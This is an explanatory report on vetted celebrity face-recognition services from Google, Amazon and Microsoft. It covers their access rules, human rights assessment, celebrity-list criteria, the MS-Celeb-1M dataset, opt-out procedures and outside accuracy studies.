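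Microsoft allows up to 50 such models per account, with up to a million people in each. A broadcaster might keep one for each channel. An organisation that already has a photo archive can load it before uploading its first video.

These models do the same job as Amazon's collections, but Microsoft requires the same approval for them as for the celebrity list, so a customer who is denied one can't switch to the other. Approved customers can get around the limits of the celebrity list. A reply on Microsoft's support forum advises a customer to train a person model if the faces in a video are not on the list.

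### What is left in 2026

In mid-2026 Microsoft still listed celebrity recognition and face identification as features of Video Indexer that require registration. Celebrity recognition for still images is closer to retirement. It exists only in version 3.2 of Azure Vision's Image Analysis and is missing from version 4.0, which Microsoft recommends. Microsoft set 13 September 2026 as the last day for versions 1.0 to 3.1.

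Microsoft will close all of Image Analysis on 25 September 2028, according to *Image Analysis Service Retiring* (DeMichillie, 2025), a notice to its business customers. Microsoft advises customers with face tasks to move to Face, and suggests GPT models, a family of general-purpose AI models, for many other kinds of image analysis. It names no replacement for the ready-made celebrity list. Face can search for people the customer has enrolled, so an archive that moved there would have to build its own gallery of famous faces. The notice does not mention Video Indexer, which may become the only Microsoft product with a celebrity list.

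### What vetting can catch, and what outsiders can't check

Vetting can stop some people before they do any harm. A stalker with a private email address will not get past the form, and neither will a company that openly asks to track shoppers around a city. An applicant can lie, but the account team already knows its business, and Microsoft can hold it to its written statement. Amazon has no such statement unless it uses its contractual right to ask.

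Approval does much less to prevent misuse once a customer has it. A broadcaster that registered to index its drama archive could submit footage of a demonstration, and the celebrity model would process it the same way. In Crampton's post, Microsoft promised technical controls in the face services, but the published rules describe no check that a picture fits the registered use. Microsoft also states that it deletes submitted images as soon as it has turned them into face vectors. This protects the people in the pictures, but it leaves investigators without the images if someone later reports abuse.

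Outsiders can check very little of this. Microsoft doesn't disclose in its rules and guidance how many organisations have applied, how many it has refused or whether it has ever withdrawn an approval. Outsiders also can't easily test the software. The Finder reporter caught Amazon's mistake because he could try the service himself. Independent testing isn't among the uses that Microsoft approves for Face, so a reporter or researcher would need an approved customer's help to run the same test on it.

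Microsoft's Standard requires a Transparency Note to give evidence of accuracy and to disclose differences between demographic groups that exceed the team's target. In its note for image analysis, Microsoft claims that the models work well regardless of race, gender identity, age or culture, apart from rare mistakes about gender and age, but it gives no error rates for celebrity recognition or for any group. Microsoft could publish those rates, along with yearly totals of applications, refusals and withdrawn approvals, without naming any customers.

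## Why did Google admit only vetted media companies, and what became of the service?

In December 2018, Google Cloud announced that it would not sell general-purpose face recognition for the time being. The announcement was a single sentence near the end of a post about using AI to detect eye disease. Google acknowledged that face recognition could help find missing people and support new assistive tools, but it wanted to work through "important technology and policy questions" first. It contrasted itself with "some other companies".

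Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote the post. He did not specify the questions or say whether Google would bar police and military customers, according to *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. In the ACLU's *Comment on Google's Commitment Not to Sell a Facial Recognition Surveillance Product* (2018), Nicole Ozer of its California branch welcomed "a strong first step", and the organisation described the post as a promise not to sell a surveillance product until the dangers were addressed. Google had promised less than that, because the words "general-purpose" left room for a narrower product, which it launched ten months later.

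Google launched celebrity recognition on 30 October 2019 as part of two existing products, Cloud Vision for images and Video Intelligence for footage. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial 'Celebrity Recognition' API that follows AI Principles* discussed the launch alongside the 2018 statement and noted that the new service was not "general purpose". Because the software still identified faces, that description depended entirely on the limits Google placed around it.

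### Google's safeguards and the misuse they could stop

Google's staff reviewed every applicant, whereas Amazon let in anyone with an account. According to Barnes and Schwartz, applicants had to be established media or entertainment companies, or partners, with an approved use. On the application form, Google Cloud asked for a workplace email address, the company's name and whether the applicant was providing services for another media company. Applicants could expect a reply within seven days. They could name their account manager at Google "if applicable", so Google, unlike Microsoft, doesn't seem to have required one.

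The review could keep out a stalker, a private detective or a shop that wanted to know when famous people came in. It also kept out people with harmless plans. A city museum that wanted to identify historical figures in old footage would probably not have counted as a media company.

Each approval covered only one project, Google's term for a workspace that holds a customer's programs and settings. If a broadcaster got approval for the project that indexed its drama archive, another department couldn't use celebrity recognition from its own project. Within the approved project, a programmer sent an ordinary face detection request with one extra setting that selected Google's built-in set of celebrities.

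Google also let approved customers use the service only on professionally produced material, such as films, television programmes and sports events. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) gives user-generated content as an example of what this ruled out. A broadcaster could therefore index its own coverage of a match but not clips fans filmed in the stands.

It is less clear whether Google allowed news footage. A camera crew's report from a demonstration is professionally filmed, and the broadcaster usually owns it. Google left news out of its examples, but its published rules didn't clearly exclude it. Google's documentation for the feature describes no automatic check that a picture is permitted, so Google mostly had to trust its customers.

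The fixed list was different because the software itself enforced it. Google filled the list with thousands of actors and athletes, using licensed photographs, and accepted removal requests. Customers couldn't add anyone, even for private use, so a studio couldn't add its extras or an employer its staff. Barnes and Schwartz explained that this was to stop the feature from being expanded to "behave more generally".

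Under its 2018 policy, Google also did not sell an equivalent of Amazon's collections or Microsoft's custom person models, so customers could not turn to another Google Cloud service to name private people, though they could still submit the unnamed faces to Amazon.

Google put its other limits into the contract. Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2020) required customers to own the footage or have adequate consent to use it with the feature, and prohibited them from using celebrity recognition for surveillance or on anyone who was not a celebrity. The last rule was impossible to follow literally, because customers often don't know who is in a shot before submitting it, and film scenes often include extras. Google presumably meant that customers should not set out to identify private people.

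Google Cloud recorded an update to the celebrity terms on 5 June 2023 but did not describe the change. By November 2025, the clause was shorter. It still banned surveillance and limited the feature to professionally filmed content, but it no longer defined a celebrity or separately banned using the feature on anyone else (Google Cloud, 2025). Customers now had to be "authorized" to use the footage, whereas the earlier version had required adequate consent.

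The 2020 terms were more explicit about enforcement when Google's own business was at stake. If Google suspected a customer of using its machine-learning services to build a competing product, it could cut off the customer immediately and require help checking whether the suspicion was correct. The celebrity clause included neither power. Google's general customer agreement may have let it act against misuse anyway, but the difference is odd for a product released with so many precautions.

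Finally, Google Cloud linked to a form for reporting suspected misuse. Through these reports, Google could learn that an approved customer had later turned to surveillance, which the initial review could not reveal. Like Amazon's promise to investigate complaints, the form depended on somebody noticing the misuse.

These precautions applied to the cloud service, but VentureBeat reported at its launch that Google had already added celebrity recognition to Google Lens, a public visual search tool for phones. So Google can't have believed that only media companies should be able to identify celebrities in pictures. The cloud restrictions make more sense as a response to scale, because a program can send millions of frames to a cloud service, whereas a person with a phone usually looks up one picture at a time.

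### The human rights assessment

Before the launch, Google commissioned and paid for a human rights assessment by BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that works with companies. BSR kept editorial control. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) is a four-page executive summary of the assessment.

BSR based its method on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out how companies should prevent and address harm to people's rights. The method includes consulting people a product might affect, talking to independent experts and paying particular attention to people at heightened risk. BSR looked at privacy, freedom of expression, security, children's rights, discrimination and access to culture. Its summary doesn't name the people BSR consulted, so readers can't tell whether they included any actors or athletes.

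BSR worked alongside Google's product team, which built recommendations into the service during development. *Respecting rights*, Google's post about its human rights work, dates the assessment to before the company created the tool, while Allison-Hope and colleagues at BSR wrote that the tool was already in development. Either way, BSR's task was to inform how Google developed a product it wanted to sell. The objectives in BSR's summary don't include advising Google whether to build it.

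One of BSR's four main findings was that nobody agrees on what a celebrity is, so each provider has to decide whom to list. If it decides badly, it may include children, on purpose or by accident.

BSR also found that providers had to address consent. In its view, people give informed consent only if they can take part in the decision and understand the risks and their rights. This is difficult in the entertainment industry, where several companies may need to obtain consent or may hold parts of the record. For example, an actor who agreed to a publicity portrait may never have considered that software could use it to find her in other people's footage. Listing someone against their will could violate their right to privacy.

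Celebrities can also be vulnerable, though BSR acknowledged that this is not obvious. They can face discrimination, harassment and hate speech on a much larger scale than most private people, both from the public and from people in their own industry who may have power over them. Fame can add to the risks a person already faces because of age, race, religion, sexuality or political beliefs. BSR worried that someone could use labelled pictures to make material that incites violence against a celebrity, or fake or misleading content about them.

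Finally, BSR found that the risk depends on the content, and considered mainstream film much safer than news, user-generated content or closed-circuit television. Google's rule on professional footage excluded the last two, but it was unclear whether it allowed news. BSR also suggested that customers might use the service in ways that reduced the diversity of material available to children, though its summary didn't explain how.

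### What Google did with the advice

BSR's summary sets out its recommendations to Google and, for most of them, what Google intended to do.

| BSR's recommendation | Google's response |
|---|---|
| Contract terms that limit the content and address copyright, hate speech, child rights, surveillance and censorship | Terms that allow only professionally filmed content the customer owns or has adequate consent to use, plus existing acceptable use policies |
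| A narrow definition of celebrity, covering only people who deliberately sought a public role | A list limited to people whose main profession involves voluntary media attention |
| An opt-out for celebrities | Removal from the list on request |
| A process to decide which customers may buy the service | Only entertainment, media and sports companies that declare an allowed use and agree to submit only professional footage, with oversight by a team from several parts of Google |
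| Regular feedback and dialogue with customers about real uses and possible misuse | No response in the summary |
| Guidance, advice and training for customers | No response in the summary |

Google acted on BSR's advice about whom to admit, whom to list and what customers could submit. Two other recommendations, for feedback and dialogue, concerned what customers do after approval. Allison-Hope and colleagues don't include them among the recommendations that Google adopted before the launch, although they don't claim that their list is complete. BSR proposed them because Google had little insight into how customers used the service and would find it hard to tell whether they were following the terms. If Google never adopted them, it had few ways besides the misuse form to learn what approved customers were doing.

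BSR wanted the contract terms to address five subjects. The clause in Google's 2020 terms mentions surveillance and covers copyright indirectly, by requiring ownership of the footage or consent to use it. It does not cover hate speech, child rights or censorship, which Google left to its general policies.

The ban on adding faces doesn't appear among BSR's published recommendations. It may have come from Google's own decision in 2018, or from discussions that BSR left out of its summary. It was arguably the strongest safeguard, because it worked even if a customer lied on the application form.

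BSR concluded that the measures together gave Google "a firm basis to reduce risks to human rights". That conclusion concerns the rules, not the software's accuracy. BSR warned that a celebrity-recognition product might identify some groups more accurately than others, for instance by race, but it could not tell whether Google's did because it did not examine performance data, which went through a separate review. BSR also acknowledged that nobody could eliminate every risk and that much depended on customers using the service responsibly.

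BSR's *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* later called the project one of the best examples BSR had seen of building human rights into product design. This is weak evidence, since BSR was paid to take part in the process it was praising. The match between BSR's recommendations and Google's published rules is better evidence because anyone can compare the two, but the comparison can't show which rules Google would have adopted without BSR's help.

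### Risks that Google could not control

BSR warned that if Google turned a customer away, a provider with weaker controls might accept the customer and allow the same abuse. This concern was realistic on launch day. IBM had retired its celebrity model in April 2018, but Microsoft's service was still generally available, as VentureBeat pointed out. A company that failed Google's review could also have opened an AWS account and started work the same day.

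Google's review still let it control its own part in any misuse, but probably did little to reduce total misuse while competing services stayed open. BSR suggested that providers agree on common standards, such as a shared definition of celebrity, opt-out procedures and contract terms. It also saw a role for public policy and regulation. It proposed that two industry initiatives, the Global Network Initiative and the Partnership on AI, investigate the use of facial recognition in censorship and surveillance.

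BSR also warned that once governments know a media company can find particular people in its footage, they may demand that it block, blur or remove scenes showing politically active celebrities. They may also ask for data about where a celebrity has been. If a government wanted an outspoken actor off the air, a broadcaster that had indexed ten years of programmes could find most of the actor's scenes in minutes.

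Customer vetting offers little protection against this danger. The broadcaster in the example may have passed Google's review honestly and used the service only on its own programmes. The risk comes from the index the service was designed to help create. A company could reduce that risk by keeping fewer records or refusing unlawful demands, but Google cannot make those decisions for it.

BSR was also concerned that celebrity recognition could be combined with other software, such as tools that recognise objects, actions, speech or sentiment. A producer could then find scenes in which certain performers look angry or carry weapons, and edit them into material that reinforces a stereotype. The limit on content would not prevent this, because every clip could come from a professional film that the producer had the right to use.

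For these reasons, BSR advised media companies to carry out their own human rights checks and set up a way for people to complain. BSR expected celebrities to find it easier to complain to the media company than to Google, because their likeness appears directly in the company's product. This is plausible for a streaming app that displays actors' names, but less so for an internal archive that outsiders never see. BSR also encouraged media companies to look for beneficial uses, such as removing negative stereotypes or boosting the careers of performers from underrepresented groups.

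### The shutdown

Google deprecated celebrity recognition on 16 September 2024, announcing that the feature would end but letting customers keep using it. It shut the feature down for both images and video on 16 September 2025, just under six years after launching it.

Google's notices don't explain why it deprecated the feature. The image and video notices use the same sentence, which states only that the feature is deprecated and will no longer be available. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, which list changes to the image product, have entries for August and December 2024 but none for the deprecation. Google had used those notes to explain why it stopped labelling people in pictures as "man" or "woman" in February 2020. It said that gender can't be inferred from appearance and that it wanted to follow its AI Principles.

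Google named no replacement for celebrity recognition. On the same day, it deprecated OCR On-Prem, a tool that reads text in images on a customer's own computers, but directed those customers to its cloud version. Google gave no reason for shutting down celebrity recognition, so the shutdown isn't evidence that vetting failed or that Google had come to consider the feature too risky.

Google gave customers a year to prepare, which may have been more than it had to give them. The image feature ran on a beta version of the software, according to its documentation, and Google's 2020 terms allowed it to discontinue beta features without notice.

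Some of Google's other pages remained out of date after the shutdown. The contract terms of November 2025 still included the celebrity clause. In August 2026, the documentation still included application instructions for media companies and forms for opting out and reporting misuse, although one copy of the application form had stopped accepting responses, according to Google Cloud. The deprecation notices are more reliable evidence of whether the service has ended because they give a specific end date.

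Google did not explain in its notices what happened to its gallery of licensed photographs or to the removal requests it had received. The shutdown did not erase the results that customers had already saved. A broadcaster that indexed its archive before September 2025 can still search the saved names and times, and a government can still demand them.

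## Who counted as a celebrity, and who decided?

The three companies used different rules to decide who belonged on their lists, and those rules explain much of why the lists differ in size. None of the companies describes asking people before adding them.

| | Google (until 2025) | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Thousands | Well over 100,000 | About 1 million faces |
| Who qualifies | Actors and athletes who live mainly by voluntarily appearing on television or in films | Anyone "famous, noteworthy, or prominent in their field" | People covered by "commonly requested data sources" |
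| Fields | Screen and sport | Politics, sport, business, entertainment, media | Whatever the sources cover |
| Stated origin | Licensed images | None | Sources "such as" IMDb, Wikipedia and top LinkedIn influencers |

Amazon's claimed figure fell from "hundreds of thousands" of people in June 2017 to "tens of thousands" in August 2021, before AWS settled on the present wording. In the 2021 announcement, AWS also promised wider coverage of celebrities around the world, so it had probably not just deleted most of its list. It seems likelier that AWS chose more cautious wording, but it gave no explanation.

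Microsoft says its service covers a million faces, presumably one per person, but warns that it may not recognise every celebrity who is known only in one region.

The companies also differ in what they disclose about their pictures. Google's pictures were licensed, but the licence comes from the copyright owner, usually a photographer or an agency, so the actor in the photograph may have had no part in the deal. AWS mentions only "sourcing new training data" in general in its FAQs. Microsoft names sites where it found people but does not make clear whether the photographs came from the same sites.

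### Profession, prominence and demand

Google's rule depended on a person's choice of profession. Someone who becomes a professional actor or athlete knows that strangers will watch, and can more or less predict whether the rule applies to them. Barnes and Schwartz introduced the rule with the words "among other criteria", so Google had further conditions that it didn't publish. They also described the rule more narrowly than BSR had in its assessment for Google. BSR's wording about voluntary media attention could have included a television presenter or a politician, but the announcement mentioned only actors and athletes.

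Amazon's rule depends on other people's attention, which a person can attract without wanting it. The words "in their field" broaden the rule further, since a leading heart surgeon is prominent in her field even if the general public wouldn't recognise her. AWS also writes that it designed the feature to include as many celebrities as possible, guided by customers' needs and feedback, so a customer's wish to find someone can help put that person on the list. Such requests will usually be innocent, as when a news archive asks for more regional politicians. But the people customers most want to find sometimes want to be left alone, and AWS doesn't describe how it would weigh that.

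Microsoft relied on lists that other people had made for purposes other than face recognition. IMDb records screen credits, including small parts and work behind the camera. Wikipedia's volunteers write about people the press has covered, including crime victims and people known for a single event. LinkedIn's influencers are people with a large professional following. Someone who was content to have a Wikipedia article may feel differently about software that can pick out their face in a crowd.

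The profession rule was the most predictable of these, but it left out presidents and prime ministers, whom a news broadcaster would want to find more than most film actors.

### MS-Celeb-1M, a million "celebrities"

The commercial lists are closed, so the best evidence of what a prominence rule can produce is a research list that Microsoft made public. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) challenged other researchers to build software that could recognise one million celebrities. They chose celebrities because recognising famous people was of public interest, and because their photographs and biographical details were already on the web, so a dataset of them could be shared.

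They chose the names in two steps:

1. They started from Freebase, a public database of more than 50 million topics, and picked out the real people. They dropped anyone whose appearance was unknown.
2. They ranked the remaining people by how often each occurred on the web, and kept the top million.

The second step had no minimum level of fame. The cutoff depended only on the length of the list, which had room for a million names. The most famous people on it each appeared in more than a million web documents, but over 90% of the names appeared in fewer than 30, and some appeared between one and ten times. Many ordinary professionals could reach that level through staff pages and conference programmes.

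For the 100,000 most-mentioned people, the researchers collected about 100 images each from popular search engines, roughly 10 million in all. They did not remove wrong pictures by hand, because there were too many. For the other 900,000 people, they released a name and an identifier but no photographs.

The test encouraged others to fill that gap. Guo and colleagues picked 1,500 people and kept most of their names secret. They set each person's chance of being picked in proportion to f raised to the power 1/√5 (about 0.45), where f is the number of documents that mentioned the person. This made someone with a million documents about 170 times as likely to be picked as someone with ten. If the chance had been proportional to f itself, the ratio would have been 100,000, and hardly anyone obscure would have been chosen. About a quarter of the test subjects came from the least-mentioned 90%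 of the list, so a team had to be able to recognise such people to score well.

Researchers at a joint laboratory of the Chinese company SenseTime used the names as search terms to find the missing faces, and added about 7 million images of another 285,000 people, according to *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021).

Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, went through the list. Most of the people with photographs were British and American actors. But when he searched their Wikipedia descriptions for "journalist", he found 798 people, with 69,219 face images in total. He also found artists, academics and activists, several of them critics of surveillance. There were 107 images of the security writer Bruce Schneier and 220 of the artist Ai Weiwei.

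The press reported these findings a little loosely. The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a Financial Times report from 2019, states that the dataset included the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen, the author Shoshana Zuboff and the former US trade commissioner Julie Brill. Harvey's table gives no image count for any of the four, which according to his key means that Microsoft distributed their names but not their photographs. This was less intrusive, but Microsoft was still inviting researchers to train systems to recognize their faces.

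Harvey's evidence shows that Microsoft applied the word "celebrity" to people who had no reason to think it covered them. Those the Financial Times contacted hadn't known they were included, and one of them, the technology writer Adam Greenfield, told the paper, "I am in no sense a public person". The evidence doesn't show that the list consisted mainly of private people. The 798 journalists make up less than 1% of the people with photographs, although a keyword search will have missed some, and several of the people Harvey names are well known by any standard.

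Microsoft took the dataset's website down in May or June 2019 (accounts differ), after the newspaper reported on its use by companies and by military researchers in China. Microsoft gave two explanations, neither of which concerned the people in the pictures. One was that the site was meant for academic purposes and had been run by an employee who had since left. The other, as *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) also records, was that "the research challenge is over".

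Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suspected a legal reason. European data protection law puts strict conditions on using biometric data to identify people. It makes an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, but Veale doubted that the people in the dataset had done so. Microsoft replied that it knew of no such legal problem.

The withdrawal came too late to have much effect. By 10 June 2019 someone had put the files on a file-sharing network, where Harvey counted 44 downloads. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned-up version for a competition that year. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used the dataset, and released a smaller version of it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study by Peng and colleagues, which found that published papers had used three image collections, including MS-Celeb-1M, hundreds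 of times in the months after they were withdrawn.

Other research teams made shorter lists that fit the word "celebrity" better, since a list of a few thousand popular names will rarely include a technology journalist. *VGG Face* (Harvey, 2021) describes a collection of 2,622 people that began with the most popular names on IMDb, and *FaceScrub Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) describes one of 695 people, also from IMDb. However, Harvey found no sign that anyone had informed the people in VGG Face or asked for their consent.

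Microsoft's commercial list and its research list, MS-Celeb-1M, both have about a million entries, but Microsoft gives different sources for the commercial one, so they should not be assumed to be the same list. Nobody outside the company can compare them. Harvey could search the research list because Microsoft had published it, but someone replying on Microsoft's support forum described the commercial list as closed and doubted that the company had released any more information about it. The number of journalists or private people on Amazon's or Microsoft's commercial lists is therefore unknown.

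### Public figures in US law

American courts have long had to decide who counts as a public figure in defamation cases. A public figure who sues over a damaging falsehood has to prove "actual malice," meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court created this test for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and extended it to other public figures in 1967.

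*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) drew the line between public and private people. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely called him a Leninist and implied that he had a criminal record. Gertz had written books and was well known in legal circles. The Court nevertheless treated him as a private person and pointed out that none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. It described three kinds of public figure:

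- A **general public figure** is so famous or notorious that the law treats them as public in every context.
- A **limited-purpose public figure** steps into a particular public controversy, or gets drawn into one, and is public only for that controversy.
- An **involuntary public figure** becomes public through no deliberate act of their own. The Court thought such people must be "exceedingly rare". In 1985 a federal appeals court put an air traffic controller in this group because he had been on duty when an airliner crashed near Washington.

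The Court made public figures meet the harder test because they can usually get the press to carry their reply to a false story, and because most of them chose a role that invites scrutiny. The second reason resembles Google's rule. The first has little to do with faces, because access to the press doesn't help an actor stop software from recognising her.

The public-figure doctrine also deals only with false statements, and a service that correctly names a face has stated something true. A ruling that someone is a public figure makes it harder for them to win a libel case, but a person's status as a public or private figure doesn't determine whether a company may store their face. Other laws, such as those on biometric data, govern that.

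A lawyer in a notorious trial may be a limited-purpose public figure, meaning she is a public figure for discussion of that trial but a private person otherwise. Once a gallery includes her face, though, the software can name her in a photo taken outside a clinic as well as in one taken on the courthouse steps. None of the three companies describes a way to list someone for only some contexts.

### Six people, three rules

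The table applies the published rules to six invented people. "Unsettled" means the company's published rules don't decide the case. Someone who meets a rule may still be missing from the list, since Amazon explicitly doesn't claim that its list is complete.

| Person | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | US defamation law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known film actor | In | In | In, through IMDb | General public figure |
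| Head of government | Out | In, under politics | In, through Wikipedia | Public official |
| Executive known on LinkedIn | Out | Unsettled | In if a "top" influencer, otherwise unsettled | Private, or limited-purpose |
| Child actor in a hit series | Unsettled | In as worded, with no age limit stated | In as worded, with no age limit stated | Unsettled |
| Newspaper journalist | Out | Unsettled | Unsettled | Private, or limited-purpose |
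| Private person in a viral video | Out | Unsettled | Unsettled | Usually private, very rarely involuntary |

Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella, the executives in the sample results from Barr and Microsoft, are easy to classify as celebrities. A sales director who posts daily about leadership to 80,000 followers is harder to classify. She has sought an audience, and Microsoft may count her as a top influencer, but it doesn't publish a cut-off. It's also unclear whether Amazon would consider her "prominent" in business.

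Google's rule required that a person make a living by appearing voluntarily. A nine-year-old actor may earn a living, but her parents probably signed the contract, and it is hard to know how freely she chose to appear. BSR had warned about children in such databases, yet Google's published rule has no minimum age. Amazon's and Microsoft's rules don't require a voluntary choice, so a famous child qualifies under both.

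By 30, the same child may be a dentist who hasn't acted for half her life. Under a strict reading of Google's rule, she would no longer qualify, because she no longer earned her living by acting. An archive would still want to index her old series, but Google didn't explain how it treated people who had retired. Barr says Amazon updates its list often but doesn't mention whether it removes people whose fame has faded.

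Google's rule excluded journalists, even a newsreader who is on television every night, because they are neither actors nor athletes. Amazon includes "media" among its fields, which probably covers newsreaders and may or may not cover newspaper reporters. Regular television appearances evidently weren't enough to get the Finder reporter onto Amazon's list. For Microsoft, much would depend on whether the journalist has a Wikipedia article.

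Suppose a man loses his temper at an airport and 40 million people watch the video. He is famous for a week. Amazon's words "famous" and "noteworthy" could cover him, and news customers might ask for him by name. If he gets a Wikipedia article, Microsoft's sources could cover him too. Once added to a gallery, he would stay there long after his fame faded unless the provider removed old names. Google's rule clearly excluded him, which fits the Supreme Court's view that people seldom become public figures by accident.

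Google's rule settles every case in the table except the child actor, while Amazon's leaves three of the six open. Much of the clarity of Google's rule comes from excluding people, including the head of government, whom American law treats as the least private person in the table.

### Getting off the list

Google and Amazon both let listed people ask to be removed. Google used one online form for both its image and video services, linked from Google Cloud's technical documentation. Amazon takes requests by email to AWS Customer Support, and AWS promises to "process the removal request". It gives no deadline and doesn't explain how it checks that the email comes from the celebrity, or whether it ever refuses.

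Microsoft publishes much more about its customers than about the people on its celebrity list. Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Image Analysis* explains what happens to the pictures customers submit and describes the list as finite, but it gives listed people no way to ask for removal. Microsoft's Limited Access rules explain how customers register and include a link for reporting abuse, but someone who simply doesn't want to be on the list has no abuse to report. In Europe, that person could try a formal objection or erasure request under data protection law, which takes more effort than filling in a form.

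When an opt-out works, the service stops returning that person's name, but customers keep their saved results and their own collections. If the provider trained the names into its network, removing one is harder than deleting an entry from a gallery. The provider also has to keep a record of the opt-out, or its next update may add the person again.

People can ask to be removed only if they know about the list. An actor would have to learn that such services exist, suspect that one of them lists her, and find a link in a manual written for programmers. Google addressed its form to readers with the words "If you are a celebrity", so a technology writer who considers himself a private person might well have decided that it wasn't meant for him. Each provider also has its own procedure, so an actor who left Google's list stayed on Amazon's.

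Anyone with an AWS account can check whether they are on Amazon's list by submitting a photograph of themselves. If the service returns the right name, they are on it. Getting no name is weaker evidence that they aren't, since the photograph may be poor. At Google, only approved media companies could run that check. A Microsoft customer can raise a support case to ask whether a face is on the list, according to the forum reply, but the person whose face it is usually isn't a customer.

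An opt-out is also much weaker than consent, because it keeps anyone who doesn't answer, while a provider seeking consent asks first and leaves those people out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list holds 10,000 people, 500 of them find out about it, and one in five of those objects. The opt-out removes 100 people. If the other 9,500 would have objected at the same rate, the list still includes 1,900 people who would have refused if asked.

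BSR presented its narrow definition of celebrity as a way to respect informed consent. The definition is a reasonable but limited substitute for consent, because people who chose to appear on screen may not have agreed to be on the list.

Asking everyone's permission first would be slow for a list of thousands and nearly impossible for a million. It would also give a veto to people who arguably shouldn't have one, such as a minister who doesn't want to be found in old footage beside a disgraced donor. Amazon's opt-out has a milder version of this problem, because AWS offers to remove any celebrity who asks and doesn't mention an exception for people in office. A child actor has the best claim to be asked, but until she is old enough to write to AWS herself, she probably depends on the parents who signed her contract to request removal.

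## How accurate were these services, and for whom?

Precision and recall measure false matches and misses separately. *Precision* is the share of returned names that are right. *Recall* is the share of a listed person's appearances that the service names correctly. Suppose a senator appears 160 times in a broadcaster's footage, and the service returns her name for 100 faces, 96 of which are hers. Its precision for her is 96%, but its recall is 60%.

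The providers have told customers little about either measure. Neither Microsoft nor AWS gives error rates in its guidance on celebrity recognition. The figures come from outsiders' tests, mostly run between 2018 and 2021. AWS announced better accuracy in August 2021 and Google has closed its service, so the figures describe only the software of that period.

### Ten years of cable news

*Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV* (Hong, Crichton and colleagues, 2020) used Amazon's celebrity feature to study who gets screen time on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. The researchers sampled a frame every three seconds from 244,038 hours of recordings, dating from January 2010 to July 2019, and found 263 million faces outside the commercials. Amazon's software named 46% of these faces. It often missed some of a person's appearances within a video, so the researchers applied its names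 to very similar faces in the same video, which covered another 11%.

The names were usually right for well-known politicians. The researchers relied on Amazon's names for 45 political figures and checked about 100 randomly chosen faces for each. Precision was 96% or higher for 39 of the 45. To estimate recall, they looked through 2,500 frames from 25 videos that they knew included the person and counted the unlabeled appearances. Recall was at least 80% for 38 of the 45. Amazon's software alone would probably have done a little worse, since the labels presumably included the extended names.

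The averages hide some large differences, as these examples show.

| Person | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 100% | 90–99% |
| Kamala Harris | 97% | 90–99% |
| Bill Clinton | 89% | 90–99% |
| Michelle Obama | 100% | 70–79% |
| Beto O'Rourke | 100% | 50–59% |
| George W. Bush | 72% | 80–89% |

Every face in the sample labelled as O'Rourke was his, but the labels missed at least four in ten of his appearances. By contrast, more than a quarter of the faces labelled as Bush belonged to other people. According to Hong and colleagues, precision depends partly on whether a lookalike is also prominent in the news.

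Amazon's software did not reliably recognize some famous people. It missed Donald Trump, who had more screen time than anyone else, so often that the researchers trained their own model to find him. They did the same for Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders and Mitt Romney to keep comparisons with Trump fair. Amazon's software did not identify Senator Dick Durbin at all, and it failed to identify 27 of the 325 news presenters in the study, including Ana Cabrera, who was on screen at CNN for more than 300 hours.

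Rare names were much less reliable. Amazon's software returned 162,307 different names. (A year later AWS claimed only "tens of thousands", which supports the view that it had changed its wording rather than deleted most of its list.) Many of the names belonged to foreign musicians, athletes and actors with no evident reason to be on American cable news. The researchers called these "doppelgangers", celebrities who were not in the footage but resembled someone who was. They drew 25 names from each band of screen time above ten minutes and checked by eye whether the real person ever appeared.

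| Total screen time under the name | Number of names | Estimated share that were doppelgangers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 129,138 | Not checked |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 25,575 | 72–80% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 5,539 | 68–84% |
| 5 to 10 hours | 795 | 52% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 860 | 4% |
| 50 hours or more | 400 | 0% |

A president or a presenter is on screen night after night, so correct labels for the same person add up, while wrong labels are spread across the list of names. With 263 million faces, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 263,000 wrong labels, enough for every name that Amazon returned to appear at least once by mistake.

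The researchers therefore kept only names with at least ten hours of screen time. That left 1,260 people, of whom an estimated 97.3% really were in the footage. But by the study's estimates, about a quarter of the names with between ten minutes and ten hours of screen time were also genuine, so the filter removed roughly 7,700 real people along with some 24,000 doppelgangers. Those totals are rough, because the estimate for each band of screen time rests on 25 names. The method also needs a great deal of footage, so it doesn't help a customer who has a single photograph and one returned name.

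### A Korean broadcaster's archive

Lee, Lee and Oh of the Korean Broadcasting System (KBS) tested an unnamed provider's cloud celebrity-recognition service on faces from Korean television in *Implementation of a Celebrity Face Recognition AI for Video Metadata Generation*. They used 355,844 images of 6,690 people from their archive, mostly Korean actors, musicians, announcers, politicians and athletes.

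The provider kept its list of celebrities secret, so the researchers counted a person as listed if the service correctly named them in at least one picture. By that measure, the list included 1,736 of the 6,690 people tested, or 26%. The service was right for 48.5% of the pictures of those 1,736 people, and for 19.2% of the pictures of all 6,690.

The lower figure mostly reflects how short the list was for KBS's purposes. The higher figure is closer to recall, and it is poor compared with the results for American politicians. Neither figure measures precision, because Lee and colleagues counted missing names and wrong names as the same error.

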